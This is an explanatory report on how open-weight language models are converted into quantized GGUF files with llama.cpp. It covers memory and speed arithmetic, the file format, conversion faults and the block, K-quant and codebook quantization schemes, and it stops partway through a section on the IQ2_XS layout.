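# Quantized and reformatted copies of open language models and the capabilities they retain

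## Why released models are copied at lower precision

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers adjusted during training. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and within days other people republish them in smaller files. They usually shrink the files by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Most of these files are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary hardware. A copy at 4 or 5 bits per weight takes less than a third of the space of a 16-bit original, so it can run on machines that don't have enough memory to load the original.

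Measurements are needed to tell how much of the original model's ability a lower-precision copy keeps. The copies also matter if the developer later wants to withdraw the model, because other people will still have working versions of it.

### What a developer publishes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. A tokenizer translates between text and these numbers. LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, in which the word "If" is token 3644. The model takes the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

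A checkpoint is the full set of a model's weights at one moment of training. Developers save many checkpoints during training and normally publish only a finished one, as a folder of files. The README for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool shows the folder for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: four large files of weights, a few small files with the model's settings and tokenizer, a licence and a use policy. Anyone who has the files can run the model offline for as long as they like.

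A model released in this way is called an open-weight model. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* defines open-weight models as those whose trained parameters can be downloaded and used locally, and reports that they made up over half of the foundation models on the market in early 2025. The term does not specify a licence, and LLaMA's terms ruled out commercial use.

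Most releases appear on the website of Hugging Face, a company that gives each model its own page, called a repository. Third parties can also open repositories, so users can find compressed copies on the same site as the original. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware.

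### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model follows from one formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Most developers publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantized formats store scaling factors alongside the rounded weights, so a nominally 8-bit file takes about 8.5 bits per weight and a 4-bit file takes 4.5 or a little more. The formula gives the following results for three typical model sizes, where a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes.

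| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8.5 bits | At 4.5 bits | A machine that holds the 4.5-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8.5 GB | 4.5 GB | Gaming card with 8 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 74 GB | 39 GB | Laptop with 64 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,063 GB | 563 GB | Data-centre server |

Actual file sizes are close to this. Llama 3.1 8B has slightly over 8 billion weights and takes up 16.1 GB at 16 bits per weight. In llama.cpp's formats, it takes up 8.5 GB as Q8_0 and 4.9 GB as Q4_K_M, a popular format that averages 4.89 bits per weight. The llama.cpp quantization README also has a table that lists the "original" 8B model at 32.1 GB and the 405B model at 1,625 GB. Those sizes assume 32 bits per weight, but Meta published the models at 16. The Q4_K_M file is about 6.5 times smaller than the 8B size in that table, but only about 3.3 times smaller than the actual download.

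Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory capacity determines the minimum hardware that can hold a model. A laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot usefully run an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, since the weights alone would fill it. At 4.5 bits, the same model leaves more than 11 GB for everything else. Gaming cards currently have at most 32 GB, on Nvidia's RTX 5090, so none can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits, although a well-equipped laptop can.

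For a trillion-parameter model, the precision of the weights determines how many data-centre accelerators are needed to hold them. According to Ma and Patterson's table, Nvidia's Blackwell B100 has eight stacks of fast memory, of a type that holds up to 48 GiB per stack. At that maximum, each accelerator would have about 412 GB, and a server with eight of them would have about 3,300 GB. Even the 16-bit weights would fit, using five of the eight accelerators, while the 8.5-bit weights would need three and the 4.5-bit weights two.

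Weights take up most of the memory a model needs, but not all of it. While generating text, a model also stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. *BOOST* (2026), a study of accelerator memory, gives 670 GB of weights for DeepSeek R1 and about 1 GB of cache per user at 32,000 tokens. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so each weight takes about 8 bits. DeepSeek released the original model at this precision, which is half the usual. On small machines, an extra gigabyte can determine whether a model fits in memory. The developer site SitePoint reports that an 8-billion-parameter model peaks at 5.4 to 5.7 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an 8 GB card, and at about 9.8 GB at 8 bits, which needs a 16 GB card.

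Buying more memory is the obvious alternative to compressing a model, but Ma and Patterson note that unexpected demand caused the prices of all kinds of memory and storage to surge in 2026.

### Why smaller files also tend to run faster

A language model runs in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the processor handles the whole prompt at once and uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the processor must read the weights again for every token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the processor uses each weight it fetches during decode only once, and its arithmetic units then sit idle until more weights arrive.

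The time per token is therefore roughly

time per token ≈ (weights + cache, in bytes) ÷ memory bandwidth

where bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read. Take Nvidia's L4, a modest data-centre card that reads 300 GB per second. The 16.1 GB of Llama 3.1 8B need at least 54 milliseconds per token, which caps the speed at 19 tokens per second. A 4.9 GB copy lifts the cap to about 61.

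A company that serves many users can reduce the effect of this bandwidth limit by processing their requests together, so that one pass over the weights yields a token for each user, but a person running one conversation on one computer cannot. The limit also narrows the speed gap between home and data-centre hardware. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that Nvidia's A100 has about 200 times the computing power of the M2 chip in a MacBook but only about 20 times the bandwidth, so for a single user the MacBook should be about 20 times slower, not 200. The company EXO compared two desktop machines in a similar way, as Willison (2025) summarised. Nvidia's DGX Spark has nearly four times the computing power of Apple's M3 Ultra but a third of its bandwidth (273 against 819 GB per second), so it is better suited to prefill and the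 Apple chip to decode.

How far does practice follow the formula? The llama.cpp README has speeds for Llama 3.1 8B in two dozen formats, on a machine that the documentation site Mintlify identifies as an Apple M2 Ultra. A selection:

| Format | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Generating (tokens/s) | Reading the prompt (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 | 923 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 | 865 |
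| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 | 822 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 | 72 | 783 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.38 | 2.23 | 80 | 852 |

Going from 16 bits to Q4_K_M shrinks the file 3.3-fold and speeds up generation 2.5-fold, a large gain but smaller than the formula predicts. Below that, speed barely improves. Q3_K_M is almost a fifth smaller than Q4_K_M but no faster. On this machine, at least, speed is a poor reason to go below 4 bits, and someone who picks a 2-bit file presumably does so because nothing bigger fits. Quantization makes reading the prompt slightly slower, as expected, because the speed of that phase depends on arithmetic and the processor must also unpack the weights.

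Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested the formula more directly by timing single-user generation with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia cards. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and a short context, the L4 reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27% of its own limit. Part of the shortfall was the time the main processor spent launching thousands of small operations. When Chen had the card replay them as one recorded batch, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%.

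Chen compared 4-bit methods on the L4 card. At 16 bits, each token took 62.3 milliseconds. A 4-bit version run through the bitsandbytes library was barely faster, at 59.4 milliseconds, although it had about a quarter as much weight data to read. A second combination of 4-bit method and software took 45.2 milliseconds, and a third, with code tuned to that generation of card, took 17.4. A smaller file can therefore make a model much faster, but only with suitable software. This partly explains why so much of the work on local models has gone into the program that runs the files.

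Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. The machine must still hold every weight in memory, but it reads only the active ones for each token, so these models run comparatively quickly for their size. Quantization helps them most by reducing the memory they need.

### llama.cpp and ggml

Meta released LLaMA in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters on 24 February 2023 (date from Willison's notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*). Researchers had to apply for access, but within days somebody posted an unofficial BitTorrent link to the files (Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). Meta's code required Nvidia hardware, so having the files was not enough to run the models.

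Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia who had earlier rewritten OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper to run on ordinary computers, published llama.cpp on 10 March. According to its first README, the main goal was to run the model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". Gerganov had written the program in an evening and did not know whether it worked correctly. It ran only the 7B model, a 4 GB file at that precision, at about 18 tokens per second, and the quality of the text typically declined after 30 or 40 tokens. He thought that a 64 GB MacBook should in theory be able to run the 65B model, and the weights would fit in memory, since they need 33 to 41 GB at 4 to 5 bits each. He listed as a limitation that he did not yet know "how much the quantization affects the quality of the generated text".

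Willison was running the 7B and 13B models on a laptop by the next day. By 13 March, other people were running the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone, at 26 seconds per token.

Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, that same year around ggml, the library of numerical routines that llama.cpp is built on. Its team joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) promised that the team would keep control of technical direction and that the code would remain open source. It also announced work on a nearly "single-click" way to turn a new model's definition in Transformers, Hugging Face's library, into a working version in llama.cpp. Willison (2026) expected this to lead to models that work with llama.cpp as soon as they are released. The main site for publishing models and the main program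 for running compressed copies now both belong to Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy.

Version 1.0.0 of llama.cpp came out on 13 November 2026, more than three and a half years after the first release. *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) describes a program for hardware ranging from consumer machines to enterprise servers. The new version number is mainly for other programmers. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), the team committed to clearly marking any update that breaks software built on its libraries. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) reports that version 1.1.1, out by 4 December, added support for new models including Qwen4.

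In a June 2026 comment that Willison reposted, Gerganov said he used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, almost daily for small coding tasks, running it on an M2 Ultra or a computer with an RTX 5090. He did not mention the precision, but 27 billion weights need 54 GB at 16 bits and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so he was almost certainly running a quantized copy on that computer.

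### Reformatting, quantizing and fine-tuning

LLaMA was reformatted and quantized within weeks of its release. Gerganov's instructions began with a script that converted Meta's files into a layout his program could read, still at 16 bits. Reformatting changes how a file arranges the weights and is meant to leave their values alone. The next command quantized the weights by rounding them to 4 bits. Quantizing changes nearly all the values, but the aim is a model that behaves as much like the original as possible, and any difference in behaviour counts as damage.

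A few days later a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour and in effect produces a new model, whereas this report is about reformatted and quantized copies. The distinction can be hard to apply on Hugging Face, where a single repository may hold a quantized copy of someone's fine-tuned version. If that copy is less capable than the developer's release, either step could be the cause.

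## How a release is converted into a GGUF file

llama.cpp still treats reformatting and quantizing as separate steps and has a program for each. A guide by Qwen, the group at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models, starts with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The first command below, adapted from that guide, turns a downloaded copy of the release into a 16-bit GGUF file. The second, in the form that Mintlify's *GGUF format* gives, makes a Q4_K_M copy of that file.

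```
python convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./Qwen3-8B --outfile model-BF16.gguf --outtype bf16
llama-quantize model-BF16.gguf model-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

### From a folder to a single file

The large files in a release's folder are normally in the safetensors format and contain the model's tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. A small file called config.json gives the architecture (the design of the network) and its dimensions, and a few others define the tokenizer. Developers used to save weights with pickle, Python's general method for saving objects, but opening a stranger's pickle file can run hidden code. Safetensors avoids that problem, as Willison (2024) noted in *29th February 2024*.

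According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the conversion script reads config.json, extracts the vocabulary and looks up the architecture's name, such as LlamaForCausalLM, in a registry that links each name to its conversion code. That code renames the tensors. For example, the first-layer tensor `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in Transformers becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF.

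For some architectures, the script also changes the order of the numbers. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, includes the code for two cases. For Llama models, the code reorders rows within each attention head. For Falcon models, which alternate three kinds of weights in one large tensor, it groups each kind into a single block. Neither change alters the values, but a program that expected the old order would use the wrong weights.

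The script then writes the weights, vocabulary and settings into one file. If the release has a chat template, the script normally includes that too. A chat template is a short piece of code that formats a conversation the way the model learned during training, with special markers where each message begins and ends.

Converting a release to a 16-bit file can change some of its values. Qwen's guide shows a conversion to FP16 but then recommends BF16, because the developers trained Qwen3 in BF16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but BF16 covers a much wider range with less precision. Converting from BF16 to FP16 therefore turns values too small for FP16 into zero.

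A publisher runs the conversion script once and runs llama-quantize once for each smaller version. Park (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능*, gives the sizes of four files for Qwen3.5-4B, a later and smaller Qwen model. The last column is calculated from the sizes.

| File | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.42 GB | 16 |
| Q6_K | 3.53 GB | 6.7 |
| Q5_K_M | 3.14 GB | 6.0 |
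| Q4_K_M | 2.74 GB | 5.2 |

The Q4_K_M file averages more than 5 bits per weight because the format keeps the tensors most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. Hugging Face suggests starting with Q4_K_M and trying the larger files if memory allows.

None of this requires much expertise. The README for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool also points to GGUF-my-repo, a Hugging Face page where people can make quantized copies without installing anything. The page updates from the latest llama.cpp code every six hours.

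### What is inside the file

A GGUF file has four parts, in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header (24 bytes) | The letters GGUF, the format's version (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Labelled settings, the vocabulary and usually the chat template |
| Tensor list | Each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file |
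| Tensor data | The weights themselves |

The metadata is a set of key-value pairs. For a Llama model, `llama.block_count` gives the number of layers and `llama.context_length` gives the context length used in training. Other keys list the tokens in order of their ID numbers and identify special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. Each tensor has its own number type, so a single file can mix levels of precision.

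A GGUF file stores everything except the weights at the start, so a program can inspect a file of many gigabytes by downloading only the beginning. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes a viewer on the company's site that lists any GGUF file's metadata and tensors.

The weights, and each tensor within them, start at a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata sets a different interval. Zeros fill any gaps. This alignment allows llama.cpp to memory-map the file. Instead of the program reading the file and building its own copy in memory, the operating system treats the file as if it were already there and fetches each piece from disk when the program first uses it. This works because the weights have the same form on disk as in the calculation, so the program doesn't have to unpack them first.

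Memory-mapping can also reduce the memory a model needs if the model rarely uses some of its weights. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized copies, describes a model with a large lookup table called an engram. Unsloth puts the table in a second GGUF file, which can stay on the computer's solid-state drive while the program reads only the rows it needs. The 8-bit version is a 62.3 GB download, but only 40.5 GB of weights have to be in memory.

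### Why a single file is easy to keep and pass on

llama.cpp's earlier formats, GGML, GGMF and GGJT, also put weights and vocabulary in one file. However, they stored the settings as an unlabelled list and did not record the architecture, so a program had no reliable way to identify the kind of model in a file. Adding a new setting also made existing files incompatible. GGUF fixed both problems by labelling every setting and requiring an entry for the architecture. Developers can now add settings without breaking older files.

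This makes a file saved today more likely to work in a few years, but doesn't guarantee it. The developers have since removed at least one number type, Q4_0_4_4, from the format. Files of that type need an older version of llama.cpp, so it makes sense to archive a copy of the program along with the model.

Running a model from a GGUF file normally requires only the file and a program that supports the model. The file includes the tokenizer and does not depend on the developer's repository. The page for *LiquidAI/LFM3-1.7B-GGUF*, a small model that Liquid AI itself released in GGUF, gives a single command that makes llama.cpp download the Q4_K_M file and start a chat server. The page also has links or instructions for LM Studio, Jan, Docker and vLLM.

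The GGUF specification has keys for the original model, its licence and the person who quantized it. They are all optional, so a file can circulate without any record of where it came from.

Some copies are incomplete or come in several pieces. Publishers can split a large model into numbered parts. In Unsloth's Qwen4 release, neither of the two main files contains the component that processes images, so someone who downloads only those files gets a model that cannot process images. Qwen3.8-27B has a module that speeds up generation by predicting several tokens ahead. Unsloth left it out of its smallest files (8.37 GB or less) to save around 500 MB. This should make generation slower without making the text worse.

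### Where conversion goes wrong

A GGUF file names the model's architecture but does not describe the computation, although the specification mentions adding a description as a possible future extension. For now, a model with a new architecture has no working GGUF copy until someone writes code for it in both the conversion script and the program that runs the file, even if the quantization would be simple. Early access to the model can shorten the wait. In its guide to Qwen4, Unsloth thanks the developer for "day zero access".

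This kind of failure is obvious, but a wrong chat template is harder to notice because the model still produces text. The model may keep writing past the end of its answer, or make tool calls in a format that the user's software cannot read. The template might also omit the instructions that switch the model's reasoning on or off.

Unsloth documents a related problem with Qwen4, but this one causes an error. One setting controls how much the model reasons before answering, and another controls whether it reasons at all. If a user sets the effort to "off" through the template's options, llama.cpp's server still leaves reasoning on by default, and the request fails because the two settings conflict. Unsloth reproduced the error on three machines, with Nvidia and Apple hardware, and found that users can avoid it by setting the effort in the main part of the request or by explicitly switching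 off reasoning as well. The weights are fine, so converting the model again would not fix the error.

Tokenizer faults can be even harder to detect. llama.cpp uses its own code to split text into tokens, which may be less accurate than the original tokenizer, according to the specification. The program may also still run when tokenizer data is missing. Many tokenizers build longer tokens by merging shorter ones according to a list of rules. Under the specification, programs should treat tokens as indivisible if a GGUF file lacks this list, and assume that all tokens are equally likely if it lacks the scores that some other tokenizers use. The model may then receive text split in ways that were rare or absent in its training. For example, if a model was trained with "1234" split into "123" and "4", but the faulty tokenizer splits it into "12" and "34", the model might do worse at arithmetic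 even if every weight is correct.

SitePoint's *GGML joins Hugging Face* reports that mismatched versions of the quantization tool and the program that runs the file cause silent failures or lower quality. The article is trade press and does not establish how common this is.

In March 2026, Gerganov wrote in a comment, which Willison reposted, that most of the problems with using local models in coding agents came from chat templates, prompt construction and the harness, which is the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions. Bugs in the code that ran the model sometimes caused problems too. Different groups develop these components, and Gerganov warned users that what they were seeing was "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way along that chain". Few people have seen more bug reports about local models than he has, though he is also defending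 them against poor first impressions.

Faults in the conversion, or in the program that runs the file, are easy to mistake for damage from quantization. Someone who gets poor answers from a 4-bit file may conclude that 4 bits are too few, even if a 16-bit file from the same conversion would have done just as badly. Two comparisons can separate the causes. If the 16-bit GGUF file performs worse than the original release in the developer's recommended software, the likely cause is the conversion or the program. If the 4-bit file performs worse than the 16-bit GGUF file, the likely cause is quantization. Many published tests make only the second comparison, which measures the effect of quantization well but can't detect faults that both files share.

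### Other formats in circulation

GGUF has several rivals, and the choice between them depends mainly on the user's hardware and software.

| Format | Storage | Main programs | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | Usually one file | llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio, Jan | Ordinary computers of most kinds |
| MLX | Folder with safetensors | MLX, LM Studio | Apple computers |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Folder with safetensors | Transformers, vLLM, TGI | Data-centre and gaming cards |
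| EXL2 and EXL3 | Folder with safetensors | ExLlama | Nvidia gaming cards |
| MLC | Weights plus a compiled program | MLC LLM, WebLLM | Phones, browsers, graphics cards |
| ONNX | Computation graph and weights | ONNX Runtime, Transformers.js | Windows computers, phones, browsers |

GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods common on servers, and their output usually goes into ordinary safetensors files. hugging-quants, a group that publishes quantized models on Hugging Face, describes its AWQ copies as suited to handling many requests at once with Transformers, vLLM or TGI (a server program from Hugging Face). MLX is Apple's framework for local AI. Hugging Face (2026) called MLX a central part of local AI when the company hired Jun Kim, the developer of the MLX-based program oMLX. Publishers often release a model in more than one format. For example, Unsloth released Qwen4 in both GGUF and MLX.

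An ONNX file, unlike a GGUF file, describes the model's computation. A program that supports every operation in the file can therefore run a new architecture without code written for that architecture.

The divisions in the table can change. According to a reply in *Where are the SOTA quantized models?*, a thread on the forum of the software company Modular, Modular's MAX engine runs some GGUF number types on ordinary processors, and GPTQ and AWQ on graphics cards. This split depended only on which code the company had written and optimised so far.

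Programs that accept GGUF may also support only part of it. vllm-metal, a version of vLLM for Apple computers, supports four model families and three of the simpler number types, which rules out Q4_K_M and the other K-quants. Its documentation states that a GGUF file "carries weights only" and tells users to supply the settings and tokenizer from elsewhere. The format can in fact store both, but vllm-metal reads only the weights, so a user who has kept only the GGUF file could run it in llama.cpp but not in vllm-metal.

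### GGUF support in Transformers

Transformers could open GGUF files from version 4.41.0, released in May 2024, but it expanded every weight as it loaded the file. An older Hugging Face documentation page, *GGUF 和 Transformers 的交互*, gives the target precision as 32 bits and explains that the feature was for training a model further before converting it back to GGUF. At that precision, the 2.74 GB file of Qwen3.5-4B would grow to nearly 17 GB, twice the size of the 16-bit original, so choosing the smaller file would not help someone with limited memory.

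On 22 September 2026, Sun announced in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* that the Transformers library could run GGUF files efficiently. Park explains that Transformers now keeps the weights packed in memory and calculates with them in that form, using code from ggml. The user specifies a repository and a file in it, and Transformers loads the tokenizer and the model from that file. On a MacBook Pro with an M2 Max chip, generation was nearly as fast as in llama.cpp.

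At launch, the packed method worked only on Macs with Apple chips and only for the Qwen3.5 family of architectures. Support for Nvidia cards may come soon. Hugging Face's *GGUF kernels* page, which covers the low-level code that works on packed weights, already lists builds for Nvidia cards under Linux and for Apple chips. The code comes directly from llama.cpp, so Hugging Face does not have to maintain a second implementation of each number type.

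## How the formats store weights in fewer bits

llama-quantize shrinks a model by replacing each 16-bit weight with a shorter code. A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values, which is too few to cover a whole tensor well, because most weights are small and a few are much larger. The GGUF formats therefore use block quantization, which divides each tensor into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

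### One scale for each block

In the simplest formats, a block is 32 consecutive weights. The file stores one scale, *d*, for the whole block and one integer, *q*, for each weight. Multiplying them gives an approximation of the original:

weight ≈ d × q

This is the symmetric form. A second form adds an offset, *m*, which all the weights in the block also share:

weight ≈ d × q + m

In the names of the older formats, the first digit is the number of bits in each code, and the second is 0 for symmetric formats (Q4_0, Q5_0 and Q8_0) or 1 for formats with an offset (Q4_1 and Q5_1).

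The ggml source code shows how weights are converted to Q4_0, whose 4-bit codes represent the integers from −8 to 7. Suppose the weight of largest magnitude in a block is 0.40.

1. The program divides 0.40 by −8, which gives a scale of −0.05.
2. To store a weight of 0.12, it divides 0.12 by −0.05, gets −2.4 and rounds this to −2.
3. When the model runs, −2 × −0.05 gives 0.10.

The weight has changed by 0.02. The scale is negative because the integers run from −8 to 7. The program divides the largest weight by −8 to get the scale, so that weight is always stored as −8, whatever its sign, and comes back almost unchanged. A weight of −0.40 in the same block would need the integer 8, which is out of range, so the program clips it to 7 and the weight comes back as −0.35.

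Q4_1 spaces its 16 values evenly between the smallest and largest weights in the block. If the weights run from −0.10 to 0.40, the step between values is 0.033, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.133. Q4_0 would use only 11 of its 16 values on this block, because the other five are below −0.10. Q8_0 divides the largest magnitude by 127 to get its step, which is about 0.003 here, so 0.12 becomes 0.1197.

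The scale and the offset take two bytes each, which leads to these sizes:

| Format | Scale and offset | Codes | Total for 32 weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 2 bytes | 16 bytes | 18 bytes | 4.5 |
| Q4_1 | 4 bytes | 16 bytes | 20 bytes | 5.0 |
| Q5_0 | 2 bytes | 20 bytes | 22 bytes | 5.5 |
| Q5_1 | 4 bytes | 20 bytes | 24 bytes | 6.0 |
| Q8_0 | 2 bytes | 32 bytes | 34 bytes | 8.5 |

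The reference table *GGML Types* has the same totals. An early-2024 header file from ggml also contains a check that stops compilation if a Q4_0 block is any other size.

Shared scales also allow llama.cpp to calculate with the packed weights. It multiplies a block's integers by the incoming values, adds up the products and then applies the scale once. Kurt (2026) notes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that some of llama.cpp's routines also round the incoming values to 8 bits during a calculation, so that most of the arithmetic is between small integers. These rounded values are not stored in the file, which contains only quantized weights.

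### How large the rounding errors are

Let Δ be the step between neighbouring values. A weight within the range of the codes is never more than Δ/2 from the nearest value. If every error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 is equally likely, the average error is zero and the variance (the average squared error) is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de, from −Δ/2 to Δ/2 = Δ²/12

With a step of 0.05, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.014.

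For weights between −a and a, Kurt gives the step of a *b*-bit format as roughly 2a ÷ (2^b − 1). Removing one bit therefore about doubles the step and multiplies the variance by about four. Under this formula, the variance grows by a factor of 4.3 from 5 bits to 4, 4.6 from 4 to 3, and 5.4 from 3 to 2. From Q8_0 to Q4_0, it grows about 250-fold.

The rule works when the weights spread across many steps, which a single outlier can prevent. Suppose one weight in a Q4_0 block is 0.40 and the other 31 lie between −0.02 and 0.02. The step is still 0.05, so all 31 round to zero. If these small weights are spread evenly over their range, an extra bit, which halves the step, cuts their average squared error by about half instead of the three quarters the rule predicts.

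Clipping causes errors larger than the half step that the derivation allows. The weight of −0.40 that came back as −0.35, for example, was off by a full step.

Even where the rule holds, it describes errors in the weights, not in the model's answers. A small error in a weight that multiplies large values can change the answers more than a large error elsewhere, so many publishers round the weights using an importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most.

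Smaller blocks limit the error an outlier causes, since it affects only the weights that share its scale. But they need more scales. A 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in a block of 32 and a full bit in a block of 16. If each block of 16 also had a 16-bit offset, a 2-bit format would take 4 bits per weight.

### K-quants and super-blocks

The K-quants reduce the storage overhead of small blocks by quantizing the scales too. In April 2023, the developer Iwan Kawrakow proposed groups of 8 weights with quantized scales, and one 16-bit scale for every 16 groups (ikawrakow, 2023, *QX_4 quantization*). The proposal was mainly for 2- and 3-bit files, but Kawrakow found that the method also beat Q4_0 at 4 bits.

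The K-quants in use today have super-blocks of 256 weights. In Q4_K, each super-block contains eight groups of 32, and each group has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit minimum. Two 16-bit numbers, *D* and *M*, convert these small integers into actual scales and minimums:

weight ≈ (D × group scale) × q − (M × group minimum)

Modular's *block_Q4_K* lists the parts of a super-block:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
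| 16-bit scale D | 2 |
| 16-bit multiplier M for the minimums | 2 |
| Eight 6-bit scales and eight 6-bit minimums | 12 |
| 256 codes of 4 bits | 128 |
| Total | 144 |

Q4_K stores 256 weights in 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0. Unlike Q4_0, it includes an offset for every 32 weights, as Q4_1 does at 5 bits per weight.

The other K-quants vary the size of the groups and the precision of their scales. Hugging Face gives these layouts:

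| Type | Groups in a super-block | Scale | Minimum | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q6_K | 16 of 16 weights | 8 bits | None | 6.5625 |
| Q5_K | 8 of 32 weights | 6 bits | 6 bits | 5.5 |
| Q4_K | 8 of 32 weights | 6 bits | 6 bits | 4.5 |
| Q3_K | 16 of 16 weights | 6 bits | None | 3.4375 |
| Q2_K | 16 of 16 weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 2.625 |

The figure for Q6_K agrees with the fields in Modular's *block_Q6_K*, which add up to 210 bytes.

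K-quant scales also come from a more careful search. Q4_0 sets the step from the largest weight alone, even if a slightly different step would fit the other 31 better. For Q2_K, ggml tries 16 further candidate steps for each group. It rounds the weights with each candidate, calculates the scale and minimum that best fit the resulting integers, and keeps the combination with the smallest total error. By default, errors in larger weights count for more. The search may clip the largest weight if this makes the rest more accurate.

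Rounding the scales adds more error, so the program rounds the weights a second time using the rounded scales that the file will store. The resulting integers partly compensate for the added error.

### Why a file is larger than its label suggests

Q4_K is a storage type for a single tensor, whereas Q4_K_M is a recipe for a whole file. The final letter stands for small, medium or large, and the larger recipes store more of the tensors at higher precision. The code in *llama quant* chooses a type for each tensor based on its name and its position in the network. For example, llama.cpp's developers designed Q3_K_XS, an extra-small recipe, to store one kind of tensor as Q4_K in the first eighth of the layers. A publisher can use the `--pure` option to give every tensor the same type.

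Kurt measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Q4_K_M file was 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit file, so it takes

16 × (1 − 0.6941) ≈ 4.89 bits per weight

This matches the figure in llama.cpp's own table for Llama 3.1 8B, but Kurt describes Q4_K_M as about 4.5 bits, which is the nominal size of the Q4_K type. The difference is larger for Q3_K_L, which Kurt describes as about 3.6 bits but which comes to 4.30 when calculated from the measured file size. That "3-bit" file is only 7% smaller than Kurt's Q4_0 file.

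The next table compares the nominal size of each format's main type with the average across a whole file of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Label | Nominal bits per weight | Actual bits per weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0% |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.56 | 0% |
| Q5_K_M | 5.50 | 5.70 | 4% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.50 | 4.89 | 9% |
| Q4_K_S | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4% |
| Q3_K_M | 3.44 | 4.00 | 16% |
| Q2_K | 2.63 | 3.16 | 20% |
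| IQ2_XS | 2.31 | 2.59 | 12% |
| IQ1_S | 1.56 | 2.00 | 28% |

The gap between a file's nominal and average bits per weight tends to widen at low precision because the tensors kept at higher precision then take up a larger share of the file. A "1-bit" file of this model averages 2 bits per weight.

The same label can also mean a different average number of bits per weight in different models. Q4_K_M averages 4.84 bits for Llama 2 7B, 4.89 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.2 for Qwen3.5-4B. This is probably because the tables that link tokens to the rest of the network take up a larger share of a small model with a large vocabulary, and the recipes store at least some of that data at higher precision. The surest way to find a file's average is to divide its size in bits by the number of weights.

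### I-quants and codebooks

At 2 bits, a format that rounds each weight separately has only four values to choose from. Most I-quants instead round several weights together. The program has a fixed table of common patterns, called a codebook. For each group of weights, the file stores the index of the pattern that fits best.

The documentation of *oxillama-quant 0.1.3*, a software library that reads GGUF files, sets out the layout of IQ2_XS. For each group of eight weights, the file stores 16 bits:

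- 9 bits select one of 512 patterns of magnitudes.
- 7 bits select one of 128 combinations of plus and minus signs.

A super-block of 256 weights has 32 such groups, which take 64 bytes. Eight bytes of 4-bit scales and a 2-byte overall scale bring the total to 74 bytes, or 2.31 bits per weight.

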